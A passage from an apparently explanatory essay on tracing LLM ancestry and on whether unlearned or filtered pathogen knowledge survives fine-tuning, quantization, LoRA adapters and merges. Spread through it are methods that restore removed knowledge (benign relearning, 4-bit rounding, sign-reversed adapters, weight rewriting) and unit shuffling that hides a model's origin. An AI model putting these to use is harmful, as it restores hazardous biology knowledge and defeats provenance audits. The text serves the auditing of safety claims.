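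That still leaves about one wrong parent in five or six, which is good enough for mapping a hub but not for accusing an uploader of a false declaration. Merges remain a weak point because the newer method takes a merge's parents from the declared record where it can, so it would miss any parent the maker had left out. In a small experiment in 2024, the team identified both parents of every merged model from the weights, but the parents were unrelated foundation models. Telling apart two parents from the same family, which is the usual case, should be much harder.

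### Testing whether two models are independent

A distance alone doesn't show whether two models are too similar for coincidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate how often two unrelated models would look as similar as the pair in question.

Their test relies on the order of units inside a layer being arbitrary. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer combines. If someone swaps unit 17 with unit 900 and moves their connections too, the model gives exactly the same answers. So unit 17 in one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in a model trained separately. In a fine-tune, unit 17 still resembles the parent's unit 17 because training started from the parent's weights.

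The tester pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then checks whether units with the same number tend to be paired. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so the p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance, can be calculated with standard statistics. The tester repeats this for every layer and combines the results.

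Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format. One of the fine-tunes had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the p-value threshold, and a threshold of 0.01 would flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly gave no sign that they were related.

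Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which changes their numbering but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that pairs the units twice, using two sets of weights in the same layer that have to be shuffled together. If the models are related, the two pairings agree whatever order the units are in. This test still identified a descendant of Llama 2 when the team replaced any one of its 32 main processing layers with a version retrained from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, although they were as expected on 141 unrelated pairs.

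Neither test covers a model that learned from another model's answers instead of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent. More importantly for removal claims, their tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling or a more distant ancestor. A fine-tune of M0 and a fine-tune of M1 would both test as related to M1. That is correct, but it doesn't tell a company whether its biology tutor comes from a model that went through the unlearning.

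### Comparing outputs

When a company offers a model only through a website or programming interface, outsiders don't have the model file but can still compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this. The tester sends the suspect model and the possible parent the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and records the first token of each answer. The models' similarity is the share of prompts for which those tokens match.

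Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester also compares the suspect with control models that are definitely not its parent. The tester identifies a candidate as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with each control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The team evaluated the test on two Hugging Face collections with a total of 483 derived models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents, and 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it reported were correct. Using more prompts uncovered more real parents but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to ancestry.

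The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the controls are all general-purpose models, two unrelated medical models may look like parent and child because both know medicine. With only four random controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported parents in the more varied collection were correct. Heavy retraining can also hide a real parent. The team didn't test the method against people who deliberately alter a model's outputs to avoid detection.

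*Stemma* (2026) also addresses cases where the suspect model returns only text. Its method needs the possible parent's scores for each candidate next token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model. It assumes that nobody has changed the suspect model or its interface to evade the test.

Output tests would have particular trouble telling M0 from M1, because unlearning should leave the two models almost identical on random prompts. Suppose a derivative agrees with M1 on 71 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with M0 on 70 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the 1-point gap could easily be due to chance. When Nikolić and colleagues test several possible parents at once, the best one also has to beat all the others. With both M0 and M1 on the list, the test would probably report no parent. Using prompts about pathogens wouldn't solve this, because a descendant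 of M1 that had relearned the material would look like a descendant of M0.

### Telling M0's descendants from M1's

Someone who has all three files can do better with some arithmetic on the distances. Let d₀ be the distance from the derivative to M0 and d₁ the distance to M1, this time measured over all the weights together. Let |u| be the length of the removal update, which is the distance between M0 and M1. Then

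c = ½ + (d₀² − d₁²) / (2|u|²)

gives the share of the removal update that is still present in the derivative. This assumes that the modifier's other changes have no overall tendency to point along the update or against it, which is plausible for unrelated training in a model with 8 billion weights.

In the table, the removal update has length 1. The two fine-tunes each moved a distance of 10 from their parent, as did M0-chat before the merge, and the adapter adds a change of length 2.

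| Derivative | Distance to M0 | Distance to M1 | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of M1 | 10.05 | 10.00 | 1 |
| M1 with the M0 adapter loaded | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Equal merge of M1 and M0-chat | 5.02 | 5.02 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tune of M0, wrongly declared as M1 | 10.00 | 10.05 | 0 |

The distances for the two fine-tunes differ by only half a per cent, so rounding or compression could easily make a nearest-neighbour method pick the wrong match. Comparing that difference with the size of the removal update makes the two cases much easier to distinguish. If someone has shuffled the hidden units, the tester has to put them back in matching order first.

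A value near 0 is strong evidence against a page's claim that M1 is the parent. A value near 0.5 is more ambiguous, since further training that undid half of the update would give the same result as an equal merge. A value near 1 supports the declared ancestry, but the pathogen knowledge may still have come back, because a modifier can expose suppressed knowledge without reversing the update that suppressed it.

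## Judging fine-tunes and compressed copies

Suppose the weights confirm that the woman's model is a fine-tune of M1, as stated on its page. Her model may have pathogen knowledge even though she added no biology and the developer's tests found no such knowledge in M1. Fine-tunes of unlearned models often do, because training on almost any text can weaken the unlearning. Rounding the weights to make a smaller file can also weaken it, even without training.

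### Why harmless training can restore knowledge

Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights and leaves most of what they held in place. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights to reduce the model's errors on new text, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect the earlier changes. If unlearning also made the model slightly worse at something the new text requires, such as answering factual questions, fine-tuning will tend to reverse the unlearning.

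Links between pieces of knowledge also matter, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on fragments that ended with "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. If they had contained it only once, it never did. The unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them.

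The same team then tested real subject matter with 70 WMDP questions, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent. It rose to 6.2 after training on public text that was loosely related to the subject but did not contain the answers. This was an important early result, but Hu and colleagues chose the text to bring the knowledge back, so it is weaker evidence about a modifier who has no such aim.

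### Ordinary fine-tuning tasks

For that modifier, the most useful experiment comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They used RMU, a common unlearning method that works on the model's activations, to make Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, unlearn dangerous biology. Then they fine-tuned the result on six everyday tasks, including solving school maths problems, sorting news stories by subject, and judging whether film reviews were favourable.

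The original model answered 64 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and unlearning cut this to 32 per cent. During later fine-tuning, the unlearned model's score averaged 58 per cent across the six tasks. The original model scored 63 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning closed about five-sixths of the gap. The average includes a measurement from early in each training run, so the finished models had probably recovered more.

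Fine-tuning also brought back copyrighted text. On a measure of word-for-word recall of BBC news articles, the model scored 58.4 before unlearning and 2.5 after unlearning with NPO, a method that treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers. Fine-tuning the model on short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to raised the score to 57.3.

The team also compared the directions in which the weights moved, using the cosine, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones. After NPO had removed the dangerous biology knowledge, the later fine-tuning had a cosine of −0.41 with the removal update, so it partly reversed that update. This complicates the measure c, the share of the removal update still present in a derivative. If a fine-tune of M1 moved the weights as far as the removal update had, with the same cosine of −0.41, c would fall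 from 1 to 0.59 even though its page correctly named M1 as the parent.

A modifier who avoids biology may still restore removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that the form of the fine-tuning sentences can matter more than their subject. The experiment used a public set of questions about 200 invented authors. After making a model unlearn ten of them, the researchers fine-tuned it either on other facts about those ten or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, then tested whether it could name the forgotten ten. In one setting, the questions about different authors brought the names back after a few training steps, while the other facts about the same ten brought back none, even after many steps.

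The researchers also reran an earlier comparison in which related text had been much more effective at restoring knowledge but had been used for more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of its advantage disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter trivia even meaningless filler text worked about as well. So a history quiz could conceivably do more to restore M1's biology answers than a biology essay would, although nobody has tested this.

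Fine-tuning on even a small amount of text can also undo unlearning. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes fine-tuning unlearned models for 200 steps of eight passages each, on encyclopaedia text, harmless biology papers or a little of the removed material. None of the unlearning methods tested was robust to fine-tuning, though the paper's own method held up best on the encyclopaedia text.

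Some removals survive ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues added a penalty during unlearning that favours weights that training on a sample task, such as school maths, would leave unchanged. With this penalty, the biology score after fine-tuning averaged 35 per cent, compared with 58 per cent without it, and the protection extended to tasks not used in the unlearning. The protection was weaker against deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge. Training on 60 samples of the removed material raised the score to 46 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for RMU without the penalty. A modifier who knows only that a developer "unlearned" something can't tell whether the removal was designed to survive fine-tuning.

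### A case where the right answer is known

In all these experiments, a language model might infer a forgotten fact from things it was supposed to keep. If so, a correct answer wouldn't prove that the unlearning had failed. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten images.

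In the main experiment, a classifier learned to sort 50,000 pictures into ten classes. The researchers then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards it recognised about half of them, much like a model retrained from scratch without them. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on only the remaining training pictures, its accuracy on the forgotten 500 rose to nearly 100 per cent with several unlearning methods. The retrained model stayed at about 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning. The remaining pictures could not have taught the classifier to recognise the 500, so the unlearned models must have kept some information from those 500.

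This comparison needed unusual pictures, because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so there would be nothing to recover. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on pictures the model had not trained on before. If language models behave similarly, fine-tuning on text that M0 has already seen, such as Wikipedia, might be riskier than fine-tuning on a company's private documents. That is a guess based on small vision models, and I would not expect a regulator or a customer to rely on it.

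Siddiqui and colleagues found that resistance was higher when unlearning had moved the weights further from their original values, but the most resistant methods also lost the most accuracy on new pictures. Anyone with both M0 and M1 can measure how far the removal moved the weights. A very small distance is a reason for suspicion, but a large one doesn't prove deletion, because a developer could move many weights a long way without touching the ones that hold the knowledge.

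### How far filtering holds

Fine-tuning a filtered model on unrelated text can't uncover knowledge of the removed subject, because the model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia articles supports this. The main risk is therefore fine-tuning on text that teaches the missing subject. The filtered models in their study withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text, from two passes through about 24,000 scientific documents. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much.

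The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can train for 100 steps can probably train for many thousands. They expect the shortage of good text to be the greater obstacle, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. Some innocent modifiers would have less trouble finding text than an attacker would. For example, a veterinary company that fine-tunes on its own archive of virology papers already has it.

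Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. If a developer uses both safeguards, a modifier may therefore remove the circuit breaking while the filtering still holds. A claim that knowledge was removed from the weights can also remain true while a product with web search answers the questions.

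The result may not carry over to stronger models, because the models in the experiment trained on only 550 billion tokens and the unfiltered one scored about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without any particular document.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) raised a more serious challenge. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but respond differently to training, so how fast a model learns a subject depends partly on which set it has. The team rewrote the weights of the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* without changing its answers or giving it new data. The rewritten model then learned the biology material about as well as the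 unfiltered model, with 69.3 per cent accuracy on the training material against 68.9 per cent. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered model.

These results cover three runs of 293 updates each, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. On questions outside the training material, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, so some difference may remain. But the work weakens the case for treating slow relearning as proof that knowledge is absent, and a developer who promises resistance up to a given amount of training should test more than one version of the weights. The work does not show that unrelated text can teach a filtered model biology, so filtering keeps its advantage when the person modifying the model has no interest in the subject.

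### Suppression during the original training

Developers can also combine the two approaches by filtering the text and suppressing the topic while the model learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents.

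They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to it afterwards raised this to 0.15 million, while suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million, more than twenty times the figure for filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size and was only a factor of three at 113 million parameters. General performance hardly changed, although answers to biology questions got somewhat worse.

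Even 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01 per cent of the text in the model's original training, or roughly the length of fifteen to twenty novels. Every method eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi used only one original training run for each model, so the factor of twenty may not hold across runs.

The 0.10 million tokens here and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* come from different kinds of tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Their models were also nearly seven times as large and had a different subject removed. DETER is good evidence that suppression adds something to filtering, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many tokens someone modifying an 8-billion-parameter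 model can safely use.

### Compressed copies

Compressing a model can undo knowledge removal. Quantizing to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a block of weights, so if the removal changed the weights only slightly, rounding can erase the change. Someone who makes a compressed copy may miss this, because people usually think of the copy as the same model in a smaller file, which is right for most purposes.

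In an 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning typically changes a weight by about 0.000001, while neighbouring 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart, according to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026). Suppose a weight is 0.012300 in M0 and unlearning makes it 0.012301 in M1. If the nearest 4-bit value is 0.0126, both round to 0.0126, and that weight is the same in the compressed copies of M0 and M1. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that rounding hides a change whenever the old and new weights fall into the same bin, the range of numbers that round to one value.

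If weights are spread evenly within their bins, the chance that such a change crosses a boundary is

0.000001 / 0.00084 ≈ 1/840.

About 839 of every 840 weights would therefore round to the same value in both models. The rest would differ by a full step, so the compressed M1 would not be an exact copy of the compressed M0. Nobody can tell from this calculation alone how much knowledge would return.

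In 2024, Zhang and colleagues first drew attention to the return of removed knowledge when a model is compressed. *Forgetting That Sticks* cites their finding of up to 83 per cent recovery after 4-bit compression. Later work has mostly confirmed the problem, but the amount of recovery varies widely. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery of more than 80 per cent in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* found that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, but scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07. *DurableUn* (2026) points out that a user of an open-weight model can cause this recovery with one line of code and no training.

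General tests may not reveal the failure. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that compression damages the forgetting more than it damages the model's usefulness. The copy could therefore match M1 on MMLU even if the unlearning has failed. As a remedy, they confine the unlearning to the layers that matter most for the forgotten material.

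Rounding a model's weights does not always restore removed knowledge. The unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) largely kept its effect at 8 and 4 bits. Some scores fluctuated at 4 bits, and the models lost some general ability, but the removed knowledge did not consistently return. Siddiqui and colleagues saw no recovery from rounding in their image classifiers, even with methods that failed badly under fine-tuning. They suggest that unlearning in a large language model spreads very small changes across many weights, making them easier to round away.

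At 8 bits each weight can take 256 values instead of 16, so more of the update should survive rounding. A good result for the 8-bit copy is therefore no evidence about the 4-bit one. Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, could also undo unlearning that depends on changes to those weights, so a pruned copy needs the same caution. Compressing a filtered model carries no comparable risk, since rounding can't add facts the model never learned.

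### When the fine-tune of M1 needs a new test

The woman can always report that M1 scored 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio. She has to decide whether that result is good enough evidence about her own model to repeat the removal claim without testing. This depends on how the developer removed the knowledge, what text she used and how much of it. If the developer doesn't give the method, she should assume the developer used unlearning.

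| How the developer removed the knowledge | What the modifier did | Repeat the claim or test? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | Trained on text that she has checked for the removed subject | Repeat it |
| Filtering only | Trained on text that covers the subject, or that nobody has checked | Test |
| Filtering only | Compressed the model without training it | Repeat it |
| Unlearning, with published fine-tuning tests | Used the same kind of text and settings, and no more tokens than the developer tested | Repeat it, with the stated limit |
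| Unlearning, with published fine-tuning tests | Used other text or settings, or more tokens | Test |
| Unlearning, without such tests | Trained on anything | Test |
| Unlearning | Compressed the model | Test, unless the developer tested the same compression method and precision |

A model with both safeguards needs the stricter treatment if its claim depends on the unlearning.

Suppose she trained on 20 million tokens of history lessons and quiz questions. M1 is an unlearned model, and its published claim includes no results for further training, so she needs a new test. M0's training text was about 750,000 times as large as hers, so her change is tiny when measured by training compute, the measure that matters in EU law. But the experiments on unlearned models give no reason to think it is too small to restore the knowledge.

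Suppose the developer had published the fuller claim that no run on up to 50 million tokens of general English text took M1 above 30 per cent. If she had used only the history lessons, with similar settings, she could repeat that claim along with its limit. She can't, because she also used the quiz questions, which differ in form from ordinary prose, and form was what brought back the forgotten authors' names.

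If M1 had been a filtered model, the quizzes would matter only for their content. She would need to search her text for pathogen biology, and even a small share could be enough to require a test. One per cent of 20 million tokens is 200,000, twice what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up on medical papers. Their measure of catching up was easy to satisfy, but she has no better figure for her own case.

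If the model scores 45 per cent on her test, she should drop the claim or try to repair the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that adding the removal update again after fine-tuning restored part of the effect, so she would need to test a repaired model again. Running 1,273 multiple-choice questions through an 8-billion-parameter model takes much less computing than fine-tuning it on 20 million tokens, so she should run them if she is in doubt.

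## Judging adapters

The man in the invented example trained his adapter on M0, and other people load it on M1. Loading it doesn't change the M1 file, so the file's hash still matches the one in the removal claim, and the claim is still true of that file. But the model they are using is M1 plus the adapter, a combination the developer never tested.

### What an adapter adds to its base

Let A and B be the two thin tables that a LoRA adapter holds for a table of weights W. The model then runs as if W were

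W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the change. For example, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used a rank of 8 and an α of 32, which multiplies BA by 4. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly like its base. Training then adjusts only A and B.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 table and a rank of 16, A has 16 rows, B has 16 columns, and together they hold

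2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.

That is 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

The product BA is the same size as W, so the adapter can still alter every weight in the table. The low rank restricts only the pattern of the changes, because A reduces the table's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers and B spreads those 16 over the 4,096 outputs. This limit may make it hard to teach a model a large subject from nothing, but it probably leaves enough room to uncover suppressed knowledge, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* recovered unlearned facts by shifting activations along a single direction.

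### How much knowledge fits in an adapter

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens. General knowledge doesn't help predict a random sequence, so any improvement in predicting it must come from storage. On a very small model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits each, the roughly 40 million parameters in a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes. Tan and colleagues did not test a model that large, but they regard their figures as lower bounds because the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

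An adapter's small size is no reason to think that it lacks the answers to WMDP-Bio. The complete answer key takes 2 bits for each of 1,273 questions, or about 320 bytes. At the same rate, the adapter for the single table above could hold the key about a hundred times over. This comparison is only rough, because the adapter would also have to recognise the questions.

Storing usable facts is harder than storing an answer key. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models on invented telephone numbers and on false statements that contradicted what the models knew. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but at any given rank, accuracy fell once there were too many facts. The form of the training text also mattered. In a test of how well a Llama model learned the contents of recent research papers, a language model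 judge gave an average grade of 3.2 to adapters trained on the papers' text and 5.9 to adapters trained on questions and answers about the papers. So training an adapter on biology questions and answers may give it more retrievable biology than training it on a textbook chapter would.

The training method matters too. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in the training data. Adapters trained to imitate the correct answers stored 92 per cent of the information in the codes, while adapters trained by reinforcement learning stored none. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces, and the model almost never guessed the codes. So a reinforcement-learning adapter is also unlikely to teach a filtered model many missing facts. It might still strengthen suppressed knowledge in an unlearned model that occasionally gets an answer right.

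### Adapters trained on the cleaned model

If the man had trained his adapter on M1, the result would carry much the same risk as a fine-tune, and perhaps more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compares the two kinds of training on a model that had unlearned the invented authors. Adapter training restored the names faster and more completely than full fine-tuning, with far less computing. This may be partly because people usually train adapters with larger adjustments at each step. Horoi and colleagues, for instance, used learning rates five to ten times higher for adapters than for full fine-tuning. But modifiers use those higher rates too, so this explanation doesn't make their adapters much safer.

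Researchers now use adapters to test unlearning with little compute. The relearning test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) trains a rank-16 adapter on 50 of the forgotten documents for five passes. The adapter changes the same tables that the unlearning changed. The test uses only one training strength, and according to the paper, a stronger attack would probably recover more from every model. The test is useful for ranking unlearning methods, but passing it would not establish that M1 is safe with every adapter.

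Filtering seems to hold up against adapters as it does against full fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested each of their models with four long training runs on biology papers. Two runs updated all the weights and two trained adapters. They used the same settings for the runs on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Their graphs show only the average and spread of the four runs, so a reader can't tell which kind of training did better. But a large recovery in either adapter run would have shown up in the average.

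The rules for deciding when to test a fine-tune therefore apply unchanged to an adapter and the base it was trained on. An adapter is easier to undo, because anyone who finds a problem can stop loading it and get back exactly M1.

### Adapters trained before the removal

The man's actual adapter was trained on M0, but its users load it on M1. The relearning tests above don't cover this case because they train on the model that has already lost the knowledge.

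There is an argument that this pairing is safer than an adapter trained on M1. Fine-tuning an unlearned model can reverse the unlearning by repairing abilities that the unlearning damaged. M0 had no such damage, so training it on history quizzes should not have pushed the weights against the removal update. In weights, the combination is

M1 + adapter = M0 + removal update + adapter,

and the whole removal update is still present, which is why c came to 1 for this pair.

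But the removed knowledge may return even if the removal update is intact. Many unlearning methods disturb the model's activations on a particular topic, and the adapter also changes activations. It was fitted to M0's activations, so its effect on M1's is hard to predict. The safety argument is plausible, but the adapter still needs to be tested.

The test is unusually easy to interpret because the tester can switch the adapter on and off. If M1 scores 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio alone and 45 per cent with the adapter, the adapter caused the increase. It may have added biology knowledge or restored access to knowledge that M1 still had. To tell these apart, the tester can load several unrelated adapters of the same rank. If they all raise the score to about 45 per cent, M1's unlearning is fragile. If only the original adapter does, its training data is worth examining.

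*Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) supports using such controls. The researchers trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. When the prompt included the article, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82 per cent of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. Most of the benefit was therefore a general improvement at extracting answers from supplied text. Without the article in the prompt, the figure was 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. A tester who supplies reference material would therefore mistake better reading for restored knowledge.

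### What the configuration records about the base

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, saves a short configuration file beside the adapter's weights. The file lists the rank, α, the tables that the adapter changes, and either the name of the base model or the folder that held it on the maker's computer. It has no field for a hash of the base weights, and its field for the base model's revision stays empty unless somebody fills it in.

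If the revision is missing, software that fetches the base by name gets the current version. If the developer replaced the weights under the name M0 with the unlearned ones, the man's adapter would start running on the unlearned model, although neither he nor his users had changed anything.

Users can also load a base model themselves, and the library attaches the adapter to whichever model they loaded. It reports an error if the tables have the wrong shapes, but M0 and M1 have identical shapes, so it doesn't detect when one is used in place of the other. Loading an M1 adapter on M0 is worse for a removal claim than loading an M0 adapter on M1. Someone could download an adapter whose page correctly names M1 as its base, load it on an old copy of M0, and believe that the pathogen knowledge is gone.

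Even a difference in numerical precision between the base models used for training and testing can distort an adapter's results. Pulici and colleagues trained their adapters on a 4-bit copy of a Llama model but at first tested them on a 16-bit copy. When they switched the tests to the 4-bit copy, the adapters' measured gain in factual recall fell by 0.045, to 0.094. The mismatch had inflated the gain by almost half without producing an error message. An adapter's page should therefore give the base model's precision along with its revision and hash.

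### Removals shipped as adapters

A developer can also train the removal itself as an adapter. O'Brien and colleagues did this with circuit breaking, using low-rank changes at six of the model's layers. The developer must then either fold the adapter into the weights or publish it as a separate file. A separate file is easy to distribute because it is small. An adapter of 40 million numbers takes about 80 megabytes at 16 bits each, while M1 takes 16 gigabytes.

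For an open-weight model, it is a weak form of removal. The user has to download M0, with all its knowledge, and then choose to load the adapter. The running model is

M0 + s × (removal adapter),

where s is a strength that the user can set. At s = 1 it is the model the developer tested. At s = 0 it is M0. At s = 0.5 half of the removal update is present, though the share of the knowledge that returns could be much more or less than half. Nobody has to intend any of this. In PEFT, activating another adapter by name switches off the one that was active before, so a user who changes to a chat adapter can turn off the removal without noticing.

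Folding the adapter into M0 and publishing only the complete M1 prevents such accidents, but it does little to stop someone who wants the knowledge back. If the removal has rank 16, another rank-16 adapter with the same A and the sign of every number in B reversed cancels it exactly. Completely cancelling a less regular change to the weights would require a larger file, but a partial reversal might restore enough of the knowledge.

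The table shows how little a matching hash proves once adapters are involved.

| What is running | Do the file hashes match the claim? | Pathogen knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| M1 with an adapter trained on M1 | Yes, for M1 | May have returned |
| M1 with an adapter trained on M0 | Yes, for M1 | Unknown until tested |
| M0 with an adapter trained on M1 | No | Present |
| M0 with the removal adapter at full strength | Yes, if the claim lists both files | As low as in the developer's tests |
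| M0 with the removal adapter at half strength | Yes, if the claim lists both files | May have partly returned |

Anyone making a claim about a removal adapter has to specify the base file, the adapter file and the adapter's strength, and state that the claim covers only that combination.

### What public adapters look like

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected those that other people had trained on the popular model Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct or its quantized copies. They kept 958 after excluding adapters that had no licence information, had tables that didn't fit the stated base model, or had invalid numbers in their weights.

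The most common rank was 16, with 286 adapters, followed by 8, with 274. About 41 per cent had a rank above 16, and one had a rank of 512. About 84 per cent changed all the main tables in both the attention part of each layer, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward part, which then processes it. Another 14 per cent changed only attention tables. Which part an adapter changes matters because Tan and colleagues found that feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size, and more than four times as much on one larger model.

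A developer who wants a removal claim to be informative about adapters could base the test settings on these figures. A test at rank 16 on all the main tables would represent a typical public adapter, and a second at rank 64 would bring coverage to about 94 per cent of the ranks in the collection. The developer would still have to guess the training text. Liu and colleagues describe the metadata of public adapters as sparse, and found it hard to work out why some were incompatible with others, partly because little is known about how their makers trained them.

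The study also suggests that adapters affect more than their makers advertise. The team tried each one on 62 tasks, adjusting its strength for each task, and the best improved on the base model by more than 5 per cent on several. Few did much better than a new adapter trained on 80 examples of the task. The team did not test for hazardous or unlearned knowledge, so the results don't show how many public adapters would undo a removal.

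### Who made the combination

Suppose users find that M1 scores 45 per cent on WMDP-Bio with the man's adapter and still scores 26 per cent without it. The developer said that M1 lacks pathogen knowledge. The man said that his adapter was trained on M0 and never mentioned pathogens. Both descriptions are accurate, yet M1 with the adapter has the knowledge.

In a literal sense, whoever loads the two files makes the combination, since it doesn't exist until then. That answer is good enough for a hobbyist at home, because he picked both files and nobody else relies on the result.

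That argument is less convincing when someone else picked the pair. If the man's page had recommended loading the adapter on M1, he would have chosen the combination and should have tested it, even though he never published it as a model. If a desktop application attaches adapters to whichever compatible base is already on the user's disk, the application's maker chose the pairing rule, and the user may not know that there are two files. Whoever chose the pair should be responsible for checking it, because that person knows which two files to test together.

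The developer of M1 has a smaller share of the responsibility, because nobody can test a model against hundreds of thousands of adapters, including ones that don't exist yet. But a developer who publishes weights in a standard format knows that people will attach adapters to them. The developer can test a few typical adapters, or state that its claim of knowledge removal covers M1 only when no adapter is attached.

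Responsibility is clearest for a company that loads the adapter on M1 and sells the result as a biology tutor. The company chose both files and can run the test, while schools see only its product. If it advertises the tutor as "built on M1, with pathogen knowledge removed", it makes the first false statement in the chain.

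## Judging merges

The third person in the invented example averaged the weights of M1 with those of M0-chat, a fine-tune of M0 without the unlearning. Whether the knowledge stays removed depends on how much of the removal update remains after averaging, and on how a model behaves with only part of that update.

### Three ways to combine weights

For n parents with weights θ₁ to θₙ, plain averaging gives

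merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n.

A weighted average counts some parents more than others.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combines changes to a model instead of whole models. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tune gives a task vector, τ. The merge adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a chosen number λ, and adds the result to the base:

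merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

With λ = 1/n this is the plain average again. The removal update u is itself a task vector.

Changes from different parents can cancel. If one fine-tune raised a weight by 0.03 and another lowered it by 0.01, the average raises it by only 0.01. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method to reduce this interference:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, 20 per cent of them in the default recipe, and setting the others to zero.
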